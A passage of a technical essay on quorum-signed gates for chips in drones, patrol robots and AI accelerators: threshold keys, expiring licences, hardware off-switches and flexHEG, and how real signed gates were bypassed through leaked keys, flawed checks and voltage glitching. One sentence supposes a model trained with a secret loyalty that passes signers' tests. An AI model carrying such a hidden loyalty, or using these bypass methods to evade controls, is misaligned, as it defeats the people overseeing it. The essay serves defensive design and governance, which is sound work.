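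Certificates can make this power hard to see. An earlier version of stboot's code, also on pkg.go.dev, expects exactly one root certificate for signing. If all the signers' certificates depend on that root, whoever holds its private key can issue enough new certificates to meet any threshold. Requiring three signatures would then protect against a dishonest signer but not a dishonest root holder.

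Threshold signers can replace a colleague without changing the chip, because they create new shares of the same private key and the public key stays the same. In the small example, a new line 7 + 6x gives the shares 2, 8 and 3. An old share doesn't work with a new one. Signer 1's old 10 and signer 2's new 8 combine to 2 × 10 + 10 × 8 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11 instead of 7. A thief who steals one share before the change and another after it therefore can't recover the key.

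However, two people who kept their old shares, 10 and 2, can still sign. New shares therefore protect against slow theft but not against a group of former signers large enough to meet the old threshold. Removing such a group requires creating a new public key and revoking the old one on every drone. Current signers could also pool their shares, willingly or under duress, and give the general the whole key. He could then sign alone, and his signatures would look exactly like theirs. Signers on a multisignature list could give away their keys too, but each later signature would still show whose key had made it.

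### An algorithm that must outlast the chip

All of this assumes that nobody can calculate a private key from a public one. In the small example, an attacker can do so without corrupting any signer, by trying powers of 2 until one equals 13. If an attacker had a general method that worked on full-size keys, a quorum would give almost no protection, because the attacker would need to apply the method only once to a threshold key, or five times to a list of five keys that use the same algorithm.

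Unlike most software, code in ROM can't switch to another algorithm in an update, so the algorithm it uses has to remain secure for as long as the chip is in service. Espressif (2026), which makes the inexpensive ESP32 microcontrollers, reports that devices of that class often stay in use for 10 to 15 years. Adding a better algorithm to later firmware doesn't protect a chip whose ROM still accepts a broken one, because an attacker can forge a signature on the first replaceable stage and remove the better algorithm.

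The long-standing worry is that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA, ECDSA and the Schnorr schemes that FROST uses. A second worry became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. They did not name the algorithms, so a chip designer can't tell from the statement whether a signature scheme already in ROM is among them.

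Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust as hard to update, and had warned that some devices may need costly hardware replacement, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Under US law, national security systems include computers that are integral to weapons.

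Post-quantum algorithms carry risk too, because they are newer and AI systems are finding weaknesses in them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers using an Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. In November the company released a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) that underlies NIST's signature standard ML-DSA.

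This attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using it against even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only on lattices much larger than those in the standards, and recommends no immediate action. But the review group expects improvements in the near future, and Otto reports that Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the standards over the long run. Unlike website operators, who can wait and see, the designer of a ROM has to decide before manufacture.

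This uncertainty supports Petrie's proposal to use several different algorithms on one chip. The review group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. OpenTitan requires support for hybrid signatures in secure boot, and its Earl Grey chip pairs ECDSA with SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA is a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, so attacks on lattice-based schemes don't affect it.

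Trezor's *Going quantum* explains why the unchangeable boardloader in the Safe 7 requires both an ECDSA and an SLH-DSA signature, with the ECDSA signature also covering the SLH-DSA one. An attacker who finds a flaw in SLH-DSA, or who breaks ECDSA with a quantum computer, still can't forge the other signature. SLH-DSA is slow to sign with, but that hardly matters for firmware, which the company signs once per release and the device checks at every start. Trezor chose ML-DSA for attestation, where the device itself has to sign quickly. Espressif has built a prototype of hybrid secure boot for its small chips, so the method doesn't require an expensive processor.

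A hybrid gate should require a quorum for each algorithm's key. Suppose any five of nine signers can jointly produce the ECDSA signature, while one office holds the SLH-DSA key. At first, new code needs approval from both the quorum and the office. Once somebody can forge ECDSA signatures, the office can approve code without the quorum, so a single signer again controls what the drones run.

Sharing a post-quantum key is harder than sharing a Schnorr key. In the small example, the signers could add their partial answers together, but an SLH-DSA signature consists of many hashes of secret values, and hashes of shares don't add up to the hash of the whole. The signers would have to compute those hashes jointly under encryption or a similar technique, which is slow. ML-DSA has more of the additive structure that sharing needs, but its signer must discard any attempt that would leak information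 about the key, and a group must do this without revealing the discarded attempts to one another. Cryptographers have designed threshold versions of ML-DSA, mainly for small groups.

A multisignature list is the simpler way to get a post-quantum quorum in a gate built now. Each signer makes an ordinary SLH-DSA signature, and the ROM code counts the signatures. The smallest standard SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. Five would add about 39 kilobytes to each release, which would fit on a drone that stores an image-recognition model.

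## What the signers approve: firmware, licences or particular models

Suppose the air force requires five of nine signatures for every stage from the ROM to the drone's control program. The general's technicians replace only one file, the weights of the recognition model, with weights trained to identify a different set of vehicles as enemy tanks. The drone still starts normally, because weights are data and its secure boot chain checks only code.

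Data-centre accelerators have the same gap. They run whatever program the customer supplies, and their firmware handles the arithmetic the same way for every model. An H100 with approved firmware will run an unapproved model unless some approved code also checks the model. Signers who approve firmware in March also have no say over how the chip's owner uses it in October.

How much the signers control depends on what they sign. They can approve firmware, an expiring usage licence, a named workload, or the hash of a particular model.

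### Firmware, approved once

A quorum that signs only firmware can refuse new code, such as a control program without the three-officer rule. But it can't refuse a use that the approved code allows, and it can't easily withdraw an approval, because a revocation affects only the machines that load it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* likewise argues that owners can block any remote "stop" message because they control what reaches the chip, so the only reliable off-switch is a permission that expires.

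Weekly renewal also makes the quorum harder to capture, because the general needs five willing signers every week, including the week of the coup. If approval were given only once, he would need five signers on a single day, perhaps years before the coup, when nothing looks wrong.

### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing system with three parts: a licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip does, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once it has used its allowance. Intel already sells a commercial version, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock processor functions.

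Others had proposed licensing AI chips, and Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gave the first detailed design. The licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the number of clock cycles allowed, the chip's identity number and the licence's own number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. After secure boot, the chip runs a loop.

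1. It looks in its memory for a valid licence. The licence must have this chip's identity number, a licence number higher than any the chip has already used, a sensible allowance and a valid signature.
2. If it finds none, it reports that it needs a licence and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
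4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

It is hard to record the licence number securely. If the chip stored it in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore the memory from an earlier copy and reuse the licence. Fuses would prevent this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, so each licence would have to cover a lot of work. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data at every start-up, which the regulator would then sign.

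To reduce the risk from a stolen key, Petrie suggests having several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence. In this design, however, the manufacturer alone signs the firmware that contains the regulators' public key, so it could still release firmware with a different key or no licensing at all.

Licences can also force owners to install updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each licence include a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would then stop working until its owner updated it. An owner who declined an update to keep a useful flaw would therefore eventually lose the use of the chip.

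The shorter the licence, the sooner a refusal to renew it takes effect. Suppose a thousand drones in constant use have licences lasting *T* hours, with expiry times spread evenly, and the signers stop renewing them. After *t* hours, a fraction *t*/*T* of the drones will have stopped. In the six hours that martial law lasted in South Korea, about 36 drones would have stopped if licences lasted a week, and all thousand if they lasted six hours.

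A general could do better than this by saving up licences while the drones stayed parked. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Licences that expire on a fixed date would be stricter, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't set back. Small systems can have such a clock, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Keyfort, a research system that uses about 750 lines of extra code to add trusted timekeeping and rollback protection to isolated programs on a processor.

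A throttle meant for data centres could leave a weapon fully working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence falls back to 1% of its performance. That would ruin a large training run, but an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and 1% of that is still plenty for a small recognition model in a weapon.

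Even a perfect licensing system of this kind controls only whether a chip may work. Guarding a border and firing on a crowd both use up clock cycles, so signers who object to one use have to refuse to license the chip for any use.

### An off-switch in ten thousand pieces

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's 2025 off-switch spreads the check across the accelerator in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending a packet of data left or right depending on its address.

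When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random 128-bit number as a nonce, and the chip sends it to whoever authorises use, who signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. Each licence works for only one nonce, so the owner can't reuse it or transfer it to another chip.

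The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

Wiring the key into the hardware removes the manufacturer's easiest override, because new firmware can't alter the circuit. It also makes the key permanent, so if enough former signers kept their old shares, they could still sign and nobody could revoke the key.

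Petrie recommends a quorum to protect the key, but leaves open who should authorise use and how they should decide. In one calculation he assumes two licences per block per day, so a thousand drones with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 million licences a day. No group of people could review each one, so servers holding the signers' key shares would have to issue them automatically until somebody intervened. If the signers were late to notice a coup, the servers would keep issuing licences for it on their behalf until then.

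The allowance disappears when the power goes off, so every start-up requires a new exchange with the authorisers. A data centre or a robot in a city could manage that, but a drone that has to start beyond radio contact could not.

### Rules that a quorum can rewrite

Licences turn a chip on or off, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would add rules about what the chip does while it is on. The idea comes from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad. Petrie and Onni Aarne developed it further in three linked reports in 2025, the first written with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann.

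The design has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer with a published design that sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. It could, for example, limit the size of training runs or keep weights encrypted whenever they leave the chip. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around the processor and the AI chip. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, optionally, destroys the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses.

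A quorum could change these rules by signing an update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes sample code that checks each update against a multisignature list. Changing a setting within an agreed range might require signatures from a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might require a much larger majority. An update could also change the list of signers.

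In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad calls this having "a quorum to change the quorum". It would let a scheme begin with one government and add others later without new chips. He would like updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes, so that signers could respond to an emergency. Machines could receive them by one-way broadcast, which would work even for computers that must never send data out. The 2025 reports suggest a compulsory update about every three months.

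There is some disagreement about how far signers should be able to bind their successors. Davidad wants updates that permanently rule out certain future rules, so that owners could trust, for example, that the mechanism would never be used for covert surveillance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, says this is probably not feasible in early versions. It would require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever repair, and precise definitions of terms like "backdoor" for that layer to apply. The second requirement seems harder.

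Rival governments might not trust any single guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each of two blocs could make its own processor to the same specification, and that the device could lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs would still have to agree on the enclosure, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

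The rules can only use what the guarantee processor can observe. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same to it whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A face-recognition system does the same arithmetic whether it is looking for a lost child or an opposition politician.

### How close flexHEG is

Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo inviting teams to work on the idea, projected convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

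*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an outside development project costing $10 million to $100 million. If the parts proved easy to integrate, deployment could follow within two to four years. The report estimates that building the mechanism into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

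As of April 2025, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use, but that is far short of a processor that can block forbidden work. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical".

Some components have developed faster. In early 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode did not yet cover workloads spread across several GPUs. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) could test a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and releases session keys only after attestation succeeds. The system provides much of the encryption that flexHEG needs, but it has no quorum and no rules about use.

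*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a trusted processor. Its design would split the optical fibres that connect an AI cluster to the outside and keep timestamped hashes of the traffic. The proposal is "conceptual for now", and it would give inspectors evidence rather than block anything.

### Approving a named workload

Signers could also approve a particular piece of work. The flexHEG reports describe two versions. A chip might refuse a large training run unless several governments had signed that specific run. Or it might need a licence for general use but always allow certain signed workloads, such as answering queries with one named model and its safeguards in place.

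*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) describes a working gate of this type, though for much smaller jobs. The prototype runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. Software normally starts an accelerator by writing values into its control registers: where to find the input and the weights, where to put the result, how large the matrices are, and finally the instruction to start. In the prototype, this takes twelve writes. The accelerator acts on whatever values the registers contain, so faulty or hostile software can change one of them or repeat an old job.

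In El-Hadedy's system, the software can no longer reach those registers. A separate board, called the authority, encrypts the full list of twelve writes together with a sequence number and a tag that reveals any alteration. The gate decrypts the list and makes the writes itself only if the tag is valid and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. In a test with a small language model that needs 210 jobs for each pass, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs over 100 runs. It blocked all 14,700 attempts to submit an altered job or reuse an old one, and it added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

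El-Hadedy also used a software model to test a gate that approves each write separately. An attacker could combine the first few writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another. In 8,000 of 11,000 attempts, the accelerator started with a combination that nobody had approved. This never happened when the gate checked the whole job first.

The prototype has one authority with a secret key that it shares with the gate. A quorum could control that authority, but the gate would not count signers. Approval also covers where the accelerator reads the weights but not their contents, so software could put a different model at the approved address and every check would pass. El-Hadedy leaves protecting stored data to other systems, which is reasonable for the problem the gate addresses, but it means that even approving every job doesn't amount to approving a model.

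These jobs are too small for people to judge usefully, since one pass of a small model would need 210 approvals. For a weapon, it would make more sense to approve a mission. The approval would set the area, the period of time and the force allowed, and the approved control program would enforce those limits.

### Approving one model

To close the gap the general's technicians used, approved code has to hash the weights before using them and compare the result with a hash the quorum has signed. Hashing a recognition model of a few megabytes takes a fraction of a second. A 400-gigabyte language model would take nearly seven minutes at one gigabyte a second, so a data centre would probably split the file and check the parts in parallel. In either case, the chip has to hash the copy in memory that it will use and then block anything from overwriting it.

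El-Hadedy's mixing experiment is relevant here too. Suppose the signers approve a cautious control program with a sensitive recognition model, and later a more aggressive program with a model that makes fewer mistakes. If they sign each file separately, the general can run the aggressive program with the earlier, more error-prone model. They should sign a single list containing the hashes of the program, the model and the settings, and the drone should accept only files that all match the list.

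A signed hash lets the signers refuse every model they haven't examined, including a slightly retrained version of an approved one. But every legitimate improvement then needs a new round of signatures. The hash also gives no assurance about how the approved model behaves. If somebody has trained a secret loyalty into the weights and the signers' tests miss it, the hash will protect that model from alteration.

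How useful it is to approve a model also depends on how general the model is. A network that only labels vehicles in images can do a limited number of things, and signers can test it on many images. A language model that takes orders in ordinary words may do very different things depending on the order, and the hash doesn't cover the order because it is an input. As weapons come to use more general models, approving the weights will determine less of what the weapon does.

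Small models can be governed without much new hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* judges that governance through protected areas of a processor is already workable for smaller models, though not yet for the largest. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and the company Mithril Security have built a proof of concept for leasing a confidential model to an untrusted customer on secure hardware that is already on sale.

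The most extreme option is to make the model part of the chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes wiring the weights into the circuit, so that replacing the model would mean replacing the chip. In the paper's test, a tiny network with 16,384 multiplications used 21% of an FPGA's logic cells when it kept its weights in ordinary storage, but needed 321% with the weights wired in, so it didn't fit. A purpose-built chip would need less space. Signers could never withdraw their approval of a wired-in model, however, and the flexHEG reports warn against irrevocable approval because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release.

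### A patrol robot in front of parliament

Suppose an interior ministry has 500 armed patrol robots in the capital. Their approved program lets them fire only at a person the recognition model identifies as holding a gun, and only after an operator confirms. It also lets an operator order the robots to form a line and push a crowd back. The minister wants them to clear peaceful protesters from the square in front of parliament.

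If the ministry's technicians write a program that fires without confirmation, the firmware gate stops them from running it. They might instead load a model retrained to identify phones as guns, and hope that hurried operators will confirm what the screen shows. Approving only the firmware would not prevent this, but also signing a hash of the approved model would, provided that the approved program checks the hash.

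But the minister may not need new software. Pushing back a crowd is an approved function, the signers have already tested the model, and a few obedient operators can give the order. Signers who approved only the firmware and the model can't refuse the order, because it doesn't need their approval. They could have restricted such orders when they reviewed the program, by insisting that the robots act against a crowd only if, say, a judge and two commanders from separate services agreed. One-time approval can be quite powerful if the signers think of the right rule in advance.

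With licences, the signers could still react on the day. If each robot's licence lasted 24 hours and the expiry times were spread evenly, 125 of the 500 would stop within six hours of the signers refusing to renew them. With one-hour licences, all 500 would stop within an hour. Patrol robots in a city are normally in radio contact, so short licences are more practical for them than for a missile. But a jammed radio link or a failure of the signers' servers would also stop the robots. Petrie suggests that licences for his off-switch last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection, but days would be far too long here.

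A partial shutdown would make short licences easier to accept. The flexHEG reports propose a baseline ruleset, mainly to protect owners from whoever issues the licences. This is a limited set of functions that a device keeps when its licence expires. A robot without a licence could keep its cameras on and drive back to its depot, but not fire or push anyone. The baseline should be very simple, because forcing owners to update it is difficult and any loophole could last for years.

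Only mission approval would let the signers block the operation against the protest before the robots left the depot. They would presumably reject it if the ministry described it honestly, but the ministry would more likely request a routine patrol of the same square. Approval for a routine patrol should therefore exclude force against crowds, which should need separate approval. Under that rule, if armed attackers stormed parliament at three in the morning, the ministry would have to reach five signers within minutes. An emergency override would avoid the delay, but if the minister could declare the emergency, the robots could clear the square without any signer's agreement.

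## How signed gates have failed, and which failures several signers prevent

The rules for the patrol robots protect parliament only if the robots refuse unapproved code. Signed gates in commercial products have failed for five main reasons: a signing key leaked, the only signer approved the wrong thing, approved code had a flaw, the code that checks signatures had a flaw, or someone physically disturbed the chip during the check. Requiring several signers helps against a leaked key or one company's mistaken approval, and it may catch flawed code if the signers review it separately. It can't fix a flaw in the code that checks signatures or stop someone from physically disturbing the chip.

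### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards because their chips are good at the repetitive calculations that Ethereum mining required. NVIDIA wanted more cards to reach gamers, so it restricted its new RTX 3060 to about half its normal mining speed.

NVIDIA presented the limit as hard to remove. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reports that on 19 February a spokesperson described a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software on the host computer that operates the card), the chip and the card's firmware. NVIDIA also said that reverting to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

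Less than four weeks later, miners had a driver that lifted the limit. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) dates the first solid confirmation to 15 March. NVIDIA itself had published the driver, version 470.05, for software developers. With it, the card computed 45 to 50 million hashes a second, compared with 25 million under the limit, Notebookcheck reports. The driver didn't yet suit large mining operations, because it seemed to work only with a single card that had a monitor attached, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked*.

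PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes NVIDIA as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that anyone could still download it.

Others kept trying to bypass the limit. The mining program NBMiner reached about 70% of full efficiency, and some miners got full use of the chip by mining two currencies at once. The hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless NVIDIA met its terms. After about a year, NiceHash released mining software that ran a later card, the RTX 3080 Ti, at 117 million hashes a second instead of 85 to 88 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* calls this the first full bypass, though it worked for only one mining algorithm and users had mixed results on other cards.

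The 2021 driver shows how a lone approval can go wrong without anyone stealing or breaking anything. A second signer, perhaps an association of game players, could have caught the mistake by installing the driver and measuring the mining speed. But a signer who accepted NVIDIA's description of the driver without testing it would have approved it too. Separate development keys like OpenTitan's would also have helped, if the cards sold in shops checked for them. Withdrawing the driver achieved little because the owners wanted to keep it, much as the general would want to keep a control program without the three-officer rule.

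More signatures would probably not have prevented the later bypass, because NiceHash's product was mining software, which owners could run without anyone's approval. The success of mining two currencies at once suggests that the limiter tried to recognise mining from the chip's workload. This is harder than checking whether a file has the right signatures, because users can disguise workloads.

### Signing keys that leaked

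Intel's Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for PCs. The computer's maker burns a hash into the hardware, and this hash determines which key can approve the start-up firmware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of such keys. In 2022, six gigabytes of firmware source code and tools appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with several private keys. In 2023, a ransomware group took 1.5 terabytes of data, including private keys, from the computer maker MSI. In 2025, Boot Guard private keys turned up in a firmware update package from another maker, Clevo.

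The makers can't repair the PCs they have already sold, because nobody can change the hash in the hardware. Whoever has the leaked key can sign firmware that those machines will accept for as long as they last. Because makers share suppliers, a key leaked from one maker may also work on another's devices.

A threshold key would have made each of these leaks much less serious. Clevo couldn't have put the whole key in an update package if the whole key had never existed in one place. But separate institutions would have to hold the shares, because if all nine had been on MSI's servers, the ransomware group could have taken them all. Matrosov and Pagani also report that companies store private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords, so some holders of shares would probably be careless too, though a five-of-nine scheme can survive four careless holders.

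Requiring several signers doesn't protect a machine that trusts the wrong key from the start. Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years of PCs and found that about 10% contained test keys that makers should have replaced before sale. Some of the certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the matching private keys was on GitHub for about six months in 2023. This affected UEFI Secure Boot, which checks software later in a PC's start-up than Boot Guard does. In the drone example, the five signers could guard their shares perfectly while the factory shipped drones that also accepted a test key. Somebody acting for the signers therefore has to inspect the keys in finished machines.

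### Flaws in code that the signer approved

Kaiser, in *Security Advisory*, describes a flaw that the security company ONEKEY found in May 2026 in the software for NVIDIA's Jetson modules for drones and robots. Someone with physical access to a device could take full control of it early in start-up and recover the key to its encrypted disk. Secure boot did not prevent this, because every signature was valid and the flaw was in a start-up script that NVIDIA had supplied and the device trusted.

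NVIDIA had reproduced the problem by mid-June. By the time ONEKEY published its findings on 3 September, NVIDIA had released fixes for all but one major branch of the software. But a drone stays exposed until somebody installs the fix and raises the rollback counter.

Several signers would have prevented this only if one of them had found the flaw before release. There is some evidence that separate reviews help. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents and used it to search the root-of-trust code of OpenTitan and two other open-source projects for security flaws. One of these projects, Caliptra, is a root of trust for data-centre chips. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, in code that experts maintain and anyone can read. Such bugs are hard to spot because the firmware can appear to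 work normally, as it did with an earlier Caliptra flaw that let certain commands run without a check on whether the sender had permission.

A single review still missed many bugs. Of 34 that the Caliptra project had already fixed, the system found 10 with one AI model and 17 with another. When MacDonald and colleagues ran it five times with the first model, 16 of the 25 issues they could match by location appeared in only one run. The agents meant to filter out false alarms also dismissed 8 of the 18 known bugs that other agents had found. Nine institutions that each did their own review would therefore probably find more bugs than a single institution would, but they would gain much less if they all read the same report from the manufacturer.

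The voting rule can reduce this benefit. If any five of nine signers can approve a release, a signer who finds a flaw has to persuade four others to refuse in order to block it. It would be better to let any signer pause a release while the rest examine a reported flaw. The pause would need a time limit, because otherwise one signer working for the general could hold up an urgent repair.

Review also requires access to the code, and Gu and colleagues found that outsiders can't see all of the H100's boot process. Opening the code lets attackers search it too, and they could use the system that MacDonald and colleagues have published. But the signers can search before release, when bugs are still easy to fix.

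However, dividing authority can make it slower to withdraw flawed software. In July 2024, Microsoft published an update that blocked software with a known way around UEFI Secure Boot. The UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintained the common list of blocked software, did not add the change to that list. Matrosov and Pagani report that devices relying on the common list stayed exposed to a publicly known bypass for about six months. A quorum could reduce this risk by requiring fewer signatures to block a flawed release than to approve a new one, as long as an approved version remained available to run.

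### Flaws in the check itself

Supermicro servers have a management controller that checks the signature on new firmware before installing it. In January 2025 the company issued a fix for a flaw in this check. Ivanov (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Binarly found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Attackers could use either to install altered firmware, and the second also bypassed the controller's root of trust. Supermicro's fix for the second flaw was also incomplete, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

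GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), the public record for the first of the 2025 flaws, lists no known exploitation as of that September. But the repeated repairs show how hard it can be to get a signature check right, even after researchers have identified the faulty part. Requiring five signatures would not have helped if the controller could still accept altered firmware as the firmware the five had signed.

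AMD made a different mistake with microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out each operation. Google researchers found they could create microcode updates that AMD's processors accepted. This was possible because, as Matrosov and Pagani recount, AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication for its processors from Zen 1 through at least Zen 4. The researchers didn't need AMD's private signing key, so splitting that key among nine institutions would not have stopped them.

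Supermicro could issue new firmware, but nobody can repair a flaw in a ROM. In 2021, AMD published a bulletin acknowledging a flaw in the boot ROM of its EPYC Milan server processors, but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used the flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, in the first working software-only attack of its kind on these chips. They assumed an attacker with full control of the server, including the ability to load older firmware.

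The researchers then found that AMD had protected certain fuses against reading but not properly against writing. This let them burn their own public key into the chip, which then accepted firmware they had signed. They could also forge the chip's attestation reports. A general who could do this to a drone could sign its firmware himself, without the quorum. The attack required no soldering, so one program could in principle be used on every machine with the same flaw.

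Signers can help with such flaws only before manufacture, by having separate experts review the ROM and the fuse controls. A quorum that starts work when the first software release is ready is too late to do this. If the signers are to be responsible for the gate, they should also have to approve the chip's design.

### Physical attacks during the check

A well-timed voltage dip can get an attacker past a security check even if the code has no ordinary bugs.

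Microsoft designed the Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, to resist this kind of attack. Its owner was a likely attacker, because a modified console could play pirated games. The boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which made it easier to review. It added random delays to make a disturbance harder to time, and it checked two signatures made with different algorithms. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the design as meant to withstand several deliberate disturbances from a persistent attacker.

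In that talk, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful attack on this ROM, which combined two voltage disturbances in one start-up. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each disturbance worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together about once in 10,000 attempts, and finding the right settings took millions of trial runs. The attack took control before the ROM enforced either signature, so requiring a third or a fifth signature would not have stopped it. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that the attack allowed unsigned code at every level of the system and that no update can fix the flaw. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and requires removing parts from the circuit board.

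Less heavily protected chips have been much easier targets. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the Tegra X2 on a Jetson module. Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes infotainment systems also use this NVIDIA chip. The researchers reactivated a hidden test program that NVIDIA had disabled in finished products, which let them run unsigned code with the highest privileges. NVIDIA reproduced the result and told them that its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

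Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, including the newest then on sale. Their voltage disturbance made the ROM accept their own public key, much as Shen and Qin later did with software. Once they had found the settings for a processor, the attack ran automatically and took 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the generation.

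| Hardware | How long it had been on sale | Reported equipment cost | Did the attackers have to open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, original model | About 12 years | No total given | Yes, to remove parts from the board |
| NVIDIA Tegra X2 | About five and a half years since its introduction | "Cheap", no total given | Yes, to remove parts and attach a transistor |
| AMD EPYC, three generations | All three still on the market | About $42 | Yes, to solder two wires to the board |

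These dates are when the attacks were published, and an intelligence agency that broke one of the chips earlier would have had no reason to announce it. Other setups cost more, but an army could still afford them. *faulTPM* (2023) extended the AMD attack to laptops, using less than $200 of equipment. *EM-Fault It Yourself* (2022) describes a device that attacks desktop and server chips with electromagnetic pulses instead of through a connection to the power supply. Its parts cost about €6,900.

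Designers can add circuits that detect voltage dips, or make the ROM repeat important checks. These measures make attacks harder, as the Xbox One's 12 years suggest, but they don't always work. Espressif redesigned its ESP32 chip in response to earlier attacks of this type, but Delvaux, Mune and colleagues still bypassed all its security features, including secure boot (*Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3*, 2024).

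### When breaking one machine at a time is enough

Making an attacker open every machine deters the attack only if doing so costs more than the attacker stands to gain. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that Microsoft wanted breaking the Xbox's protection to cost more than ten games, or about $600. This is a sensible target against piracy, because few customers would spend $600 to avoid buying a few games. But at $600 each, the general could break the protection on a hundred drones for $60,000, which is very little for control of a country.

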